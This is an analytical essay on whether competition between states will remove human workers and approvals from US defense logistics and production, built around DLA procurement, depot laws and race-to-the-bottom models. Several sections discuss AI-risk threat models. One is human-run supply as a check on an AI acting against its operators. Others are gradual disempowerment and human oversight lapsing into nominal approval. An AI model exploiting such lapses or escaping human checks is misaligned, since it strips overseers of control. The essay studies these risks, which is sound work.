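# Whether Competition Between States Will Remove People from Defense Logistics and Production

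## What defense logistics and production involve, and what removing people would mean

Defense logistics is the work of forecasting what armed forces will need, buying it, storing it, moving it and keeping it in repair. Defense production is the making of weapons, parts and ammunition. Software and machines already do part of this work. Competing states have a reason to automate more of it, because a force that gets its parts and shells sooner can fight sooner and for longer. Researchers disagree about whether that pressure will remove people from the system, partly because they differ on what removing them would mean.

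Defense logistics and production have three parts: supply and transport, depots, and factories. In the United States, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys, stores and distributes supplies, and US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo worldwide. The armed forces store, overhaul and repair equipment at depots. The Department of the Air Force's *Aircraft and Equipment Maintenance Management* (2026) lists depot work as overhauling, upgrading or rebuilding parts and assemblies, and testing and reclaiming equipment. Private firms own most of the factories that supply American forces.

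MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news outlet, reported from a conference in October 2026 that DLA supports between $55 billion and $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year and handles roughly 13 billion transactions. DLA says it has about 25,000 staff and manages over 5 million items. That is about half a million transactions a year for each employee, so people can review at most a small fraction of them. DLA is only one of the Defense Department's buyers and, by its own count, accounts for about 11% of the department's obligations.

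### One spare part, from forecast to aircraft

A hypothetical hydraulic pump for an Air Force transport aircraft illustrates the steps that American rules and officials describe.

A purchase of pumps begins with a forecast. The Air Force sends the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) an estimate of how many it will need, and DLA makes its own statistical forecast. *Enhancing Air Force support* (Shelton, 2024) described a dashboard, then in testing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, that combines the two for the next 24 months and flags likely backorders. DLA demand planners work through the items in order of priority and leave notes on their work, which their supervisors use to track progress. A forecast doesn't commit any money, so the authorization that matters comes at the purchase.

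The forecasts have often been poor. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2023) cited a DLA figure of 20% accuracy for spare-part forecasts across all the services. DLA has since set a target of 85% for weapon systems by the end of fiscal year 2026. Part of the problem starts with the people who order the parts. Skelton (2026) reported in *Richmond course offers a new perspective on the people behind wholesale logistics* that in 2015 Marine aviation units canceled nearly 44% of one class of urgent order, for parts needed to get equipment working again, because they no longer needed them. The share is now about 22.7%, a drop that a DLA program officer credits mostly to training and closer contact between the units and the agency. When a unit cancels without recording why, planners lose information about future demand that a better algorithm at DLA cannot recover.

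The next step is to buy the pump. DLA reports that it placed 3.9 million orders in fiscal year 2025 and that 94% of them were automated. About 90% were delivery orders, which draw on an existing long-term contract and take less than a day. Another 3% or so were automated purchase orders, which take less than 12 days, and staff made the remaining 6% by hand. If our pump is in that last group, a buyer does the work and a contracting officer, an official with the power to commit government money, authorizes it. If a long-term contract covers the pump, a contracting officer has already signed that contract, perhaps years earlier, and the signature covers every pump ordered under it. These are percentages of orders, not dollars, so they don't show how much of the spending was automated. A single agreement can be as large as the 20-year, $50 billion contract for Patriot missile parts that DLA signed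 the same year.

A manufacturer then has to make the pump. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, told the conference that MeriTalk covered that some weapon parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver. Automating an order so that it goes out in an afternoon saves little of that time. The manufacturer's employees do the work and its managers supervise them, while the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) oversees the manufacturer for the Pentagon. The standard contract clause that DCMA (2014) cites as the source of its authority requires the manufacturer to keep an inspection system acceptable to the government and to offer only parts that have passed inspection under it. *Defense Inventory* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined this oversight on 15 spare-parts contracts. It describes DCMA staff measuring parts, testing whether they worked,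 evaluating production processes and, in the lightest cases, looking over the outside of the parts and counting them. The report is old, so it is cited here only to show what the job involves.

Inspecting a part and accepting it are separate acts. An inspector may stamp the crate, but under the Pentagon's purchasing guidance, *PGI 246.4*, the stamp does not mean that the government has accepted the contents. The usual evidence of acceptance is a signed certificate, the DD Form 250. If a pump is slightly out of specification and its failure could bring down the aircraft, the inspector cannot approve it. *Subpart 246.4* of the defense purchasing rules reserves that decision for the head of the organization responsible for the part's design, called the design control activity, who may delegate it only for minor defects.

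The pump now stays in a DLA warehouse until a unit orders it. Warehouse workers handle it, increasingly on instructions from a warehouse management system that DLA installed at five more distribution sites in fiscal year 2025. The unit's order in effect authorizes the shipment. If the pump is urgent, DLA employees called expediters work to speed its delivery. At the Warner Robins depot in Georgia, DLA supplies nearly all the parts the Air Force's maintenance complex requires. Boggs's *Red-Hot rush* describes a team of expediters there, with their own supervisor, whose work matters most when an overhauled aircraft needs one more part to complete its tests.

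Last, a mechanic fits the part. Air Force rules require a roster of sensitive tasks, and a supervisor or commander must approve each person who may do them. For example, if a tool is lost during the work and can't be found, only someone approved by the maintenance group commander or a delegate may clear the aircraft. The Department of the Air Force also does not let technicians take shortcuts or depart from technical orders during "Red Ball" maintenance, its term for urgent repairs, normally in the last two hours before takeoff. If the repair changes the aircraft's status, a certified person has to redo the formal release before the aircraft flies. Similarly, under the British MOD's *Regulatory Article 4812*, the certification of release is the signature of an authorized individual.

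These are mostly peacetime rules, and they are weak evidence of what a maintenance crew does under bombardment. But they show where the human checks are, the points where work stops until a person has reviewed or approved it. The pump must pass such checks at acceptance and at release for flight, while a purchase may or may not require one. Between checks, people do a great deal of work without needing approval for each task.

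### Three things "removing people" can mean

Removing people can mean employing fewer workers. Suppose a pump manufacturer installs an automated machining line and cuts the crew from forty to six. The crew is 85% smaller, but authority over the pumps hasn't changed, because a foreman still runs the line and a government representative still signs for them.

Removing people can also mean that no person supervises the work. The warehouse could keep all its pickers but replace their supervisor with software that assigns each task, sets the order of work and records who has fallen behind. A person would still check and accept the pump when it arrives, and another would still release the aircraft it is fitted to.

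Removing people can also mean that no one has to approve a decision. The automated delivery order comes closest to this. DLA still employs about 25,000 people, including buyers and supervisors, but an order may go to the supplier without anyone reviewing it. Whether this counts as removing a person is arguable, because the contracting officer approved the contract. If the contract fixes the item, price and quantity, little is left to decide and little is lost without a review, but if it lets software choose among suppliers or judge how many pumps a war will need, the officer's approval covers much less of the decision.

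The last case includes nominal approval, in which an official keeps the power to approve on paper but lacks the time, information or power to refuse. For example, the government representative at the pump factory might have several hundred certificates to sign before lunch and no chance to open a crate. Someone who only counted signatures would conclude that the check was still in place.

Removing people can mean cutting jobs or reducing human control, and one can happen without the other. An armed force worried about faulty software might hire more inspectors while letting software place more of its orders. Much writing on automation confuses the two meanings, usually by treating job losses as a measure of lost control.

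### Degrees of control, bots and agents

Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish three degrees of human control that also apply to supply. A person is in the loop when they must approve each action, as the certified person must before the aircraft flies. A person is on the loop when they watch and can intervene, but the work goes ahead unless they do. A person is out of the loop when they neither approve the actions nor watch them with the power to intervene.

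Outsiders can easily misjudge which of these applies. Karen Gonzalez Navarette, who manages supply for a Marine aviation squadron in Japan, told Skelton that units often assume a request is "just an automated process and nobody's watching our requisition." On a course at DLA's Richmond center, she learned that someone was expediting the requisition, so the people she had thought were out of the loop were at least on the loop.

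A person on the loop has less control as volume rises. DLA makes more than 11,000 awards a day, or about 23 a minute over an eight-hour day, which is too many for anyone to read. The person sees only the cases that software has flagged, so their control depends on the software flagging the right ones.

The kind of software matters too. A software bot carries out a fixed office procedure, such as copying figures from a supplier's form into a contract file, with or without a person starting it. DLA had 182 active bots in fiscal year 2025. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a series of steps and uses tools to carry them out. An agent told to keep a squadron supplied with hydraulic pumps might check the forecast, find that the usual maker is running late, ask two others for quotes, compare the quotes and draft an order. No one would need to specify those steps beforehand.

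Someone who reviews a bot's procedure once has, bugs aside, reviewed every run of it, so an office can know fairly well what it has authorized without reviewing each transaction. Approving an agent's instructions leaves much more undecided, because the instructions set a goal and the agent may take different steps toward it each time.

### Why the question bears on AI risk

AI systems need chips, electricity and buildings, and they depend on people to make, deliver and repair them. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI see some protection in this dependence, because a system that acted against its operators' wishes would still need technicians to replace its failed parts and drivers to deliver new ones, and those people could refuse. A supply system that could make, deliver and repair physical goods without people would weaken that protection.

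Defense supply deserves particular attention because its designers want it to keep working while an enemy tries to stop it, which would also make it hard for anyone else to stop. It also has a strong claim on scarce materials in wartime, and it makes and moves weapons. But it relies heavily on outside firms. DLA alone buys from more than 8,500 suppliers, about 80% of them small businesses, and those firms have suppliers of their own. An armed force could automate every depot it owns and still depend on people in thousands of machine shops.

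Removing people from defense production can mean removing the workers or removing the need for human approval, and the worrying case is losing both. A plant that needs thirty technicians but no human approval still depends on people, who could walk out. A plant with no workers loses that check, but an official who must sign off on its output can still refuse, provided the machinery really does wait for the signature.

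There are three main positions on whether rivalry between states will lead to people's removal. According to the race argument, each state will drop human checks because a rival that dropped them first would gain an advantage. Others expect states to keep people in place because defense supply needs vetted staff, someone to hold responsible and systems that work under attack. A third group expects competition to move people in supply offices, depots and factories from routine tasks toward supervision and handling exceptions, without removing them. All three positions are consistent with a warehouse employing fewer workers, so employment figures won't show which is right. It would help more to know whether the remaining people can still stop an order, a shipment or a production run, and whether they ever do, but that evidence is harder to get.

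## The argument that rivalry between states will push people out

The race argument has four premises:

1. Faster supply wins wars. A force that gets shells, fuel and repaired aircraft sooner gains enough to affect the outcome.
2. Human checks cost speed, because work stops at each one until a person acts.
3. Machines can do without the checks. Automated ordering, transport and production still work well enough when nobody reviews them.
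4. No state can afford to abstain. A state that keeps its checks after its rival has dropped them does worse than if it had dropped its own.

If all four premises are true, both states drop their checks, even if each would prefer that both kept them. The argument doesn't assume that any government wants machines to run its supply, so officials' good intentions are only weak evidence against it. But the conclusion depends on every premise, and some are much weaker than others.

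Dropping a review shortens the lead time, the time from recognizing a need to receiving the item, by a larger proportion when the other steps are quick. Suppose a review takes two weeks. If the part takes two years to make, dropping the review shortens the wait by about 2%. If the part is already in a warehouse three days from the unit, dropping the review cuts the wait from 17 days to three. The race argument is therefore much stronger for distributing existing goods than for making new ones, where materials, machining and testing take most of the time.

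An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that software can cut the time needed to gather and interpret information to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still moves at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Its main example is repairing software flaws. On one industry tracker, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Supply agencies run on software, so a repair that waits two days for a reviewer could come too late. However, the piece limits its argument to cases like software repair and lists logistics among the fields where people add real value.

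### States that need their people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the race argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the title phrase to mean that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of ordinary replacements, without any AI system seizing power.

Their reasoning starts from why governments serve people at all. People vote, but governments also need them to work, pay taxes and fight. This need gives people some leverage even in a dictatorship, which still has to staff its police and army. A government that mistreats its security forces too badly risks a coup, and individual soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the work of Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, for the view that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they depended on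 them. They also point out that states living on oil revenue tax their citizens less and have less need to listen to them.

If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, citizens' leverage over their government shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues write about police, intelligence services and armies, but the same reasoning applies to the people who supply them. A government at war needs machinists, truck drivers and dockworkers, who can strike, slow down or quit, so it has to pay them and keep some of their goodwill. A government with automated plants and ports would need much less of that goodwill.

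Rivalry could push people out even if a state saw this danger and wanted to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on humans for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that hand more power to AI. They also expect a firm that insists on strict human oversight of its investments and supply chain to lose business to one that doesn't. Commercial pressure could therefore remove people from privately owned defense plants without any decision by the Pentagon.

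Another proposed mechanism that matters for supply is that people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which can help bring automation about. A depot that expects robots to overhaul its pumps in ten years has little reason to train apprentices now. When its older mechanics retire, it may have to automate whether or not the robots are good enough.

A state might also remove people from its supply system to tighten control at home. Officials can take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on principle, and AI systems would do none of this if their owners could control them. A ruler who fears his own generals might therefore automate the supply of ammunition even if he had no foreign rival. So if people do disappear from a state's supply system, that alone won't show that rivalry with other states pushed them out.

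Kulveit and colleagues say only that countries relying on people "might" be at a disadvantage. They cite general works on AI and strategy, but no case in which a state lost ground because it kept people in its supply system. The comparison with oil states is also limited, since those states still need soldiers and mechanics. The argument establishes that states have an incentive to remove people, but the strength of that incentive in defense supply depends on how much better machines perform there without them.

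### How a check can lapse without a decision to drop it

A state can lose a human check without deciding to remove it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario, presented as hypothetical and speculative, in which people at first check AI output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the organization drops the checks to save money. In this scenario, companies and countries that resist lose out to those that go along. The paper is mainly about the kind of AI that such competition would favor, but its account of how oversight ends applies directly to supply. For example, someone will eventually question the need for a warehouse inspector who has rejected nothing in three years.

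An error-free record can be weaker evidence than it looks. If an office reviews 1,000 automated orders and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound. At DLA's 11,000 awards a day, that rate would mean about 33 bad orders daily. A peacetime record is also weak evidence of how the software would perform once an enemy began feeding it false data. An office that drops a check after a quiet year may be mistaking luck for reliability, and according to the race argument, its rivals will push it to drop the check.

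Selection among states is also slower than selection among firms. Firms go bankrupt every day, while great powers rarely disappear, and years may pass between wars that test their supply systems. Hendrycks can reply that the selection acts on AI systems, which can go through many generations in a short time, and that organizations with worse designs copy better ones. A state could then drop its checks after seeing a rival's system work and imitating it, without first losing a war. But imitation can be slow too. *Engines of Power*, a study of how armed forces adopted electricity, found that the technology took many decades to spread across military branches, and that how fully a military benefited depended on the civilian industry and skilled workers behind it.

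*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a later stage, when a state can no longer go back. AI systems begin with emails and office tasks and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Rivals then need AI just to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. Governments have to depend on automated defense because a modern force without it would lose. No one deliberately hands over control at any point. Each step saves some time or money and looks sensible when officials take it.

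Hendrycks and colleagues also expect competition to weaken the human approvals that remain. An officer who has to approve machine recommendations at the pace of battle may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept," which would make the approval nominal. They still want a human backstop for important military decisions, and they consider human approval more important for severe or escalatory attacks than for every minor engagement. If a state applied the same rule to supply, it would drop most of its human checks but keep many of the most important ones. Software could order nearly all its hydraulic pumps, while people would still control decisions such as moving a large stock of missiles toward a border, which a rival might take as preparation for an attack.

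*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes the pressure to replace people with AI from the pressures to cede control to it and to reduce human oversight. These pressures can differ in strength. A state short of mechanics has a reason to buy repair robots even if it sees no gain in letting them approve an aircraft for flight.

The claim that states cannot escape competition for long dates back at least to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize him, Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition constrains how societies use technology on a large scale, even though people are free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. Kulveit and colleagues also cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who wrote more bluntly that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

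Dafoe's point explains how a state could keep its inspectors through decades of peace without refuting the race argument. It also makes the argument hard to test, because supporters can always say the pressure has yet to arrive. To make it testable, they would need to name a date, or a condition such as a long war, after which the checks should be gone. The claim from MacInnes and colleagues is easier to apply. If effective practices become mandatory, the question for supply is whether dropping the checks is effective.

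### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to develop the first powerful AI. It shows how competitors can cut safety precautions even though a disaster would harm all of them. The paper suggests that the model also applies to other technology races with a large prize for coming first.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

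A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a rival with a working AI gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains the team about εse/μ. The cut also has a cost: in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

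s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. More information increases the risk in this example, which rises from 50% to about 67% if the two bitter enemies know their own capabilities, or each other's as well. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions it can take while staying ahead of the runner-up, so the risk is higher when the race is close.

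In a supply race, μ would stand for factories, stockpiles, ships, trained workers and anything else, apart from skipping checks, that makes one state better supplied than another. In the model, two bitter enemies take full precautions once μ reaches 2, when capability can affect the score twice as much as dropping every precaution. Defense production may well have a μ that high, since approvals account for little of the wait for a new part. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concede that even a state with a superintelligent AI's designs for a new defense might be able to build it only as fast as its existing industry allowed. μ is more likely to be low for distribution during a war, especially when two forces have similar stocks and roads.

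The model's assumption that a disaster is equally bad for everyone fits supply worse than its other assumptions do. If an American ordering system sends the wrong pumps to Japan, China does not suffer. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, made the related objection that developers have a reason to make their systems safe in at least some respects, because an unsafe system may not work in the real world. This objection is strong for supply because a state removes checks to get parts to its forces faster, and software that orders the wrong parts defeats that purpose.

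### Who pays when supply fails

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on who bears the harm from removing human checks on supply. Two states each decide whether to keep the checks or remove them. If both keep them, each scores 0. If only one removes them, it gains 5 from faster supply and its rival loses 5. If both remove them, these gains and losses cancel out.

Removing checks also leads to failures, such as wrong parts, undetected fraud or ammunition sent to the wrong port. The expected damage from a state's failures, meaning their probability times the damage they do, is 8.

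If each state bears all the harm from its own failures, both keep their checks. A state that removed its checks alone would score 5 − 8 = −3, below the 0 it would score if both kept them. If its rival had already removed its checks, the state would score −5 by keeping its own and −8 by removing them. Each state therefore does better by keeping its checks, whatever its rival does.

Now suppose that the two states share the cost of every failure equally. A state that removes its checks while its rival keeps them gets 5 − 4 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets if both keep them. If the rival removes its checks, the state gets −5 − 4 = −9 by keeping its own and −8 by removing them. Both states therefore remove their checks, and each ends up 8 worse off than if both had kept them.

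Last, suppose that each state again bears the losses from its own failures, but better machines have cut the expected loss to 4. A state that removes its checks while its rival keeps them gets 1 instead of 0, and a state that removes them after its rival has done so gets −4 instead of −5. Both states therefore remove their checks, and each ends up 4 worse off than if both had kept them.

| Cost of failure | Remove alone | Keep while rival removes | Both remove | What the states do |
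|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, owner pays | −3 | −5 | −8 | Both keep, each scores 0 |
| 8, shared equally | 1 | −9 | −8 | Both remove, each scores −8 |
| 4, owner pays | 1 | −5 | −4 | Both remove, each scores −4 |

Removing checks changes a state's score by *a* − *kF*, whatever its rival does, where *a* is the gain from speed, *F* is the expected harm from failure, and *k* is the share of that harm that falls on the owner. The state therefore removes them when *kF* is smaller than *a*. If both states do so, the advantage disappears and each is left *F* worse off.

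A broken supply system usually hurts its owner first, so k is close to 1. A state that removes checks too early therefore helps its rival, because its own forces are left waiting for parts. Once failure is rare enough, however, removing checks gives a state an advantage. Suppose removing them brings a gain of 5 and one serious failure brings a loss of 80. At a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss is 8, so both states keep their checks. At 5%, it is 4, so both remove them. The switch comes at 6.25%, where the expected loss equals the gain.

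Oddly, halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% leaves both states worse off, because they now trust machines that neither trusted before. The loss is greatest just after the machines become reliable enough for both states to trust them, and it shrinks toward zero as they improve further. The argument over whether states will remove people therefore depends partly on measured failure rates, and a prediction that they will do so soon holds only if those rates are already low.

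Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of a highly capable AI endangers every other state too. This case fits the version of the game in which states share the damage from a failure, where competition gives much less protection. A state would learn quickly from missing pumps and misdirected trucks. But it would have a weaker incentive to guard against a failure that mostly harmed others, and a good record with pumps would be little evidence of how likely such a failure was. The reassuring result for ordinary supply errors therefore doesn't extend to the loss of control that worries AI researchers most.

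States can also misjudge how much harm a failure would do. If both believe the harm is 4 when it is really 8, both remove their checks and each ends up 8 worse off, even though each bears the harm from its own mistakes. The article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives reasons to expect the United States to underestimate this harm, including the military's "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and program managers who exaggerate what a technology will do in order to get money. A state that discovers its error in time can restore the checks, unless it has already lost the people who knew how to do them.

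Two states that would both lose by removing their checks have a reason to agree to keep them, but such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent test that experts would accept. Human checks on supply would be at least as hard to verify, because a satellite photograph can't show whether an official read an order before approving it. When kF is larger than a, a state keeps its checks even without a treaty, which makes this condition a more dependable reason for restraint while it holds.

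### What officials say about speed

Some officials give rivalry as a reason to automate supply. At a conference in November 2025, Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, said that the agency had to move at pace "to keep up with our adversaries in China and Russia." Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) reported that, as a next step, he also wanted the agency's roughly 10,000 automated orders a day to stay automated "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it."

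An order kicks out when the software can't complete it, perhaps because a price has changed or a supplier has closed. Sending fewer such orders to people could simply mean cleaner data and fewer pointless interruptions. It could also mean that software decides the awkward cases, where a buyer's judgment matters most. It's unclear from Roberts's remark which he meant. But he said that DLA's investment focused on deterministic models, which give the same output for the same input, and on a high degree of confidence in the results. That suggests that the agency doesn't yet regard failures as minor.

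Major General Stephanie Howard, who directs DLA's new center for adopting AI, gave a stronger warning in August 2026. She said DLA "could become irrelevant" if it ignored the technology and carried on as before (Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). But she named no foreign rival, and an agency can become irrelevant because its customers in the armed forces find a better way to get parts, so her remark is weak evidence of a race between states. Howard also said that AI agents would free employees for harder problems rather than remove their jobs, and her deputy, Sean De Lorenzo, said that DLA never intended AI to replace staff. Officials who need nervous employees to cooperate would say this whether or not it was true, but these statements are still hard to read as a plan to remove people.

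As a "quick win," De Lorenzo wants to use AI to reduce the number of steps in complex processes. Some of those steps presumably involve copying data from one system to another and could be removed without loss, but others may be human checks. An agency that measured success only by the number of steps it cut would have no reason to treat the two differently.

The clearest official statement about speed is in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued on January 9, 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins." He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy doesn't define alignment. An AI researcher would take it to mean whether a system does what its operators want, while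 an official might take it to mean agreement among offices.

To put that ranking into practice, the memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it names testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. Hegseth said in a speech on the strategy that the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven leading projects, Enterprise Agents, is to develop AI agents for the department's office work, which could include purchasing.

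The department's chief AI office will rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and effect. An office that keeps a slow review could therefore lose money to a faster one. Hendrycks describes this kind of selection pressure, but here it comes from a budget rule inside one government, and a later secretary could change that rule without China's agreement.

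The strategy is strong evidence of motive but much weaker evidence that people are leaving supply work. Its unclassified text doesn't mention logistics or call for staff cuts, and under the strategy the department would give AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel. Most of the checks it targets are reviews that an AI system has to pass before the department uses it. Dropping one of these reviews isn't the same as letting the system buy pumps without approval, but it would make doing so riskier, because the software would reach the purchasing office with less testing.

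To show that people have been removed, an official would have to point to a decision that a person used to approve and that software now makes alone. The 10,000 automated orders a day are the closest example, though most of them fall under contracts that an official has already signed.

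## The argument that states will keep people who can be held responsible

The argument for keeping people in defense supply starts from a state's need to know who spent the money, released the ammunition or certified the part, and to be able to punish that person for carelessness or corruption. A contracting officer's signature, for example, authorizes a purchase and also shows investigators whom to question if the money disappears. Software can't be fined or court-martialed. An agency can replace a faulty ordering program, but the program won't work more carefully to avoid being replaced, the way a clerk will to avoid prison.

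Unlike most objections to the race argument, this one doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. Even if software certified pumps more accurately than any inspector, a state might want an inspector's name on each certificate so that someone could be held responsible for the rare pump that failed. In the earlier game with invented numbers, a state gained *a* − *kF* by removing its checks, where *a* was the gain from speed and *kF* was its own share of the expected harm. If losing the responsible person reduced that gain by *r*, the state would gain *a* − *kF* − *r*. With a gain of 5 from speed and an expected loss of 4, both states removed their checks, but both would keep them if *r* were above 1.

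A state may be able to avoid *r* through nominal approval, which gives it nearly all of the speed and still leaves a name on file. This preserves part of the value of responsibility, since a minister can still dismiss someone after a scandal. But it removes the deterrent, because an official who had no time to read the order could not have acted differently. The argument therefore gives us some confidence that names will stay on documents. It supports the prediction that human checks will stay too only if states will insist on approvers who can refuse.

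### The officials who answer for money, property and parts

American rules make a named person responsible at several points in the supply system. A contracting officer's authority comes from a formal grant called a warrant. A certifying officer approves payments and is personally liable for improper ones. An accountable property officer is responsible for equipment and stock. If the Air Force's hydraulic pump is overpriced, paid for twice or missing from the warehouse, a different official is responsible for each failure.

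Personal liability gives an official the strongest reason to refuse, but it is hard to combine with high volume. Suppose a certifying officer answers for 2,000 automated payments a day, averaging $5,000 each. If the software gets one payment in a thousand wrong, the officer is responsible for two bad payments a day, or about $2.5 million over a working year. Few people would take that job. The state could hire many more officers and give each one far fewer payments. Or it could excuse errors that the officer had no reasonable chance of catching, but then the officer would stay with little reason to worry about any particular payment.

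A more practical arrangement makes the officer answer for the system instead of for each payment. The officer tests the software, samples its output and stops it when something looks wrong. If 5% of payments are bad, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% are bad, the same sample will catch one about 6% of the time. Sampling can therefore detect software that has broken down, but it will probably miss a single crooked payment. This arrangement also moves the officer from "in the loop" (approving each payment) to "on the loop" (supervising the system). The officer still has real responsibility, but supervising the system takes far fewer people than checking each payment.

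The Pentagon has adopted a similar rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, under which developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or modifies. Teams must treat such code as unverified, review it in the same or a similar way as human-written code, and record which AI models they used. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The instruction covers software across the department, so it should apply to programs that order parts. But once a person has approved a change to such a program, the instruction requires no further review of the orders the program places, however many there are.

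American law also reserves "inherently governmental" work for government staff. The main purpose of this category is to decide what an agency may hand to a contractor. The depot laws, in the U.S. Code's *Contracting for Performance of Civilian Commercial or Industrial Type Functions* (2024), normally require the Defense Department to show that its own civilians would be cheaper before it takes work back from a contractor on cost grounds. The saving must be at least 10% of the function's personnel costs or $10 million, whichever is less. The laws exempt inherently governmental work, buying functions, and critical functions that the government needs for its own expertise. Congress has therefore accepted that having government staff do such work can be worth more than the saving. But it made that choice with contractors in mind. An agency that runs its own purchasing software hasn't given the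 work to a contractor, and a category that sorts people by employer is poorly suited to deciding how much of an official's judgment a machine may replace.

Signatures work best when they come with evidence. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, created to govern submarine safety after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963, requires signed evidence at each step. Such a signature is harder to reduce to a formality than a bare approval, because an auditor can ask to see the test or inspection behind it. If the evidence is missing, the auditor doesn't need to prove what the signer was thinking. This approach suits a submarine, where the number of critical steps is large but finite and a failure can kill the whole crew, but it is much less suited to a day's worth of spare-part orders. Software can also produce the records itself, and the signer's value then depends on whether anyone still inspects the hardware.

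### What the depot laws require

Two sections of the U.S. Code come closest to guaranteeing human work in military repair. Section 2464 of Title 10 requires the Defense Department to maintain a core logistics capability, the ability to repair the equipment the armed forces need for their war plans. The government must own and operate this capability, "including Government personnel" and government equipment and buildings. The stated purpose is a "ready and controlled source of technical competence" for mobilization and other emergencies. Depots must be able to repair a new mission-essential weapon within four years of its initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use it. The department must also give depots enough peacetime work to stay competent, while preserving their capacity for a surge. Congress exempted some equipment, including nuclear aircraft carriers, secret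 programs with special access controls, and ordinary commercial products.

Under Section 2466, a military department or defense agency may spend at most 50% of its depot maintenance money in any fiscal year on contracts with outside firms. It must spend the rest on work performed "by employees of the Department of Defense," who may be civilian or military.

So both laws require people, and government ownership alone would not satisfy either. But neither sets a minimum number, and neither mentions automation. A government depot could replace most of its mechanics with robots and still have government personnel doing government work. If a single technician watched an entire plant, an auditor might object that the machines were performing the work, not the employee. The text doesn't settle when that objection would be right, or whether money for the robots counts as money spent on work by employees.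 Section 2466 also has no rules for how contractors do their share, so a private firm could automate all of it.

The laws also concern who repairs equipment, and they don't give those people the power to approve or refuse. Section 2464 would allow software to set every mechanic's tasks and decide which aircraft to repair first. Other rules require the checks at the end of a repair, such as the formal release of an aircraft for flight. A depot could therefore lose most of its human checks without breaking either law.

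Congress measures the core capability in a way that makes automation hard to see. Every two years, the secretary must report, in direct labor hours, how much repair capability the armed forces need and how much work the depots have available to sustain it. Suppose that overhauling a pump takes 100 hours of labor and robots cut this to 15. The depot repairs as many pumps as before, but both the requirement and the workload fall by 85% in the report, and no shortfall appears. A legislator reading it wouldn't necessarily learn whether the depot could still repair the pumps if the robots failed.

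Other sections in the same chapter protect depot workers from particular kinds of cuts. Section 2472 forbids the department from managing depot staff by a maximum number of employees and requires it to manage them "solely on the basis of the available workload" and funds. A secretary therefore can't simply order a depot to cut a fifth of its staff. But the same rule lets the staff shrink if machines reduce the work left for people. The chapter also sets minimum capital investment for certain depots, which could pay for robots as well as building repairs. Another section has notification requirements for reengineering a function, so Congress might at least hear about a large automation project in advance.

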